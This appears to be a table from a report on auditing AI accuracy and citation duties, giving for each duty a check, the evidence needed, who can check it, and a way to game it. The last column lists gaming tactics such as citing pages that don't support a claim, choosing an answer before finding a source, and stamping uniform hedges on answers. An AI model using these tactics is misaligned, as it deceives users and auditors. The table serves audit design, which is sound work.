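| Cite sources that support the claim | Have people label a random sample, with or without a judge model | The answers and the full cited pages | A regulator or researchers | Pad the answer with easy claims, or copy the source |
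| Cite sources that suit the question | Compare each source with an agreed list | The same, and a list that the field accepts | A professional body | Cite respectable pages that don't support the claim |
| Cite only sources the model used | Change the retrieved pages and run the system again | Stored search results and a way to rerun the system | The company, or a regulator with its help | Decide on the answer, then quote a page that agrees |
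| Take reasonable steps towards accurate attribution (UK) | Compare the steps taken with those available | Internal documents, test results and a sample of answers | The CMA | Write a policy, run checks and ignore the results |
| Explain how factuality is measured (UK) | See whether another team could repeat the measurement | The published text, and internal documents to confirm it | Publishers in part, the CMA in full | Describe "systems and raters" without a sample size or a definition of error |
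| Invest in reducing errors (DeepSeek) | Compare error rates before and after on the same questions | Accounts and both versions of the system | The Italian authority | Spend the money and leave the error rate unchanged |
| State confidence that matches accuracy | Measure calibration error and AUROC | Many questions with known answers | Any well-funded tester | Print the system's average accuracy under every answer |
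| Hedge in line with the model's own confidence | Ask each question about 20 times and compare the answers | Repeated access at fixed settings | An outsider, if the company allows it | Write "about even" everywhere, or reduce the randomness of the answers |
| Acknowledge uncertainty where evidence conflicts (US agencies) | Put questions to the system that experts agree are unsettled | The answers and a panel of experts | The agency buying the model | Add "experts disagree" to every answer |
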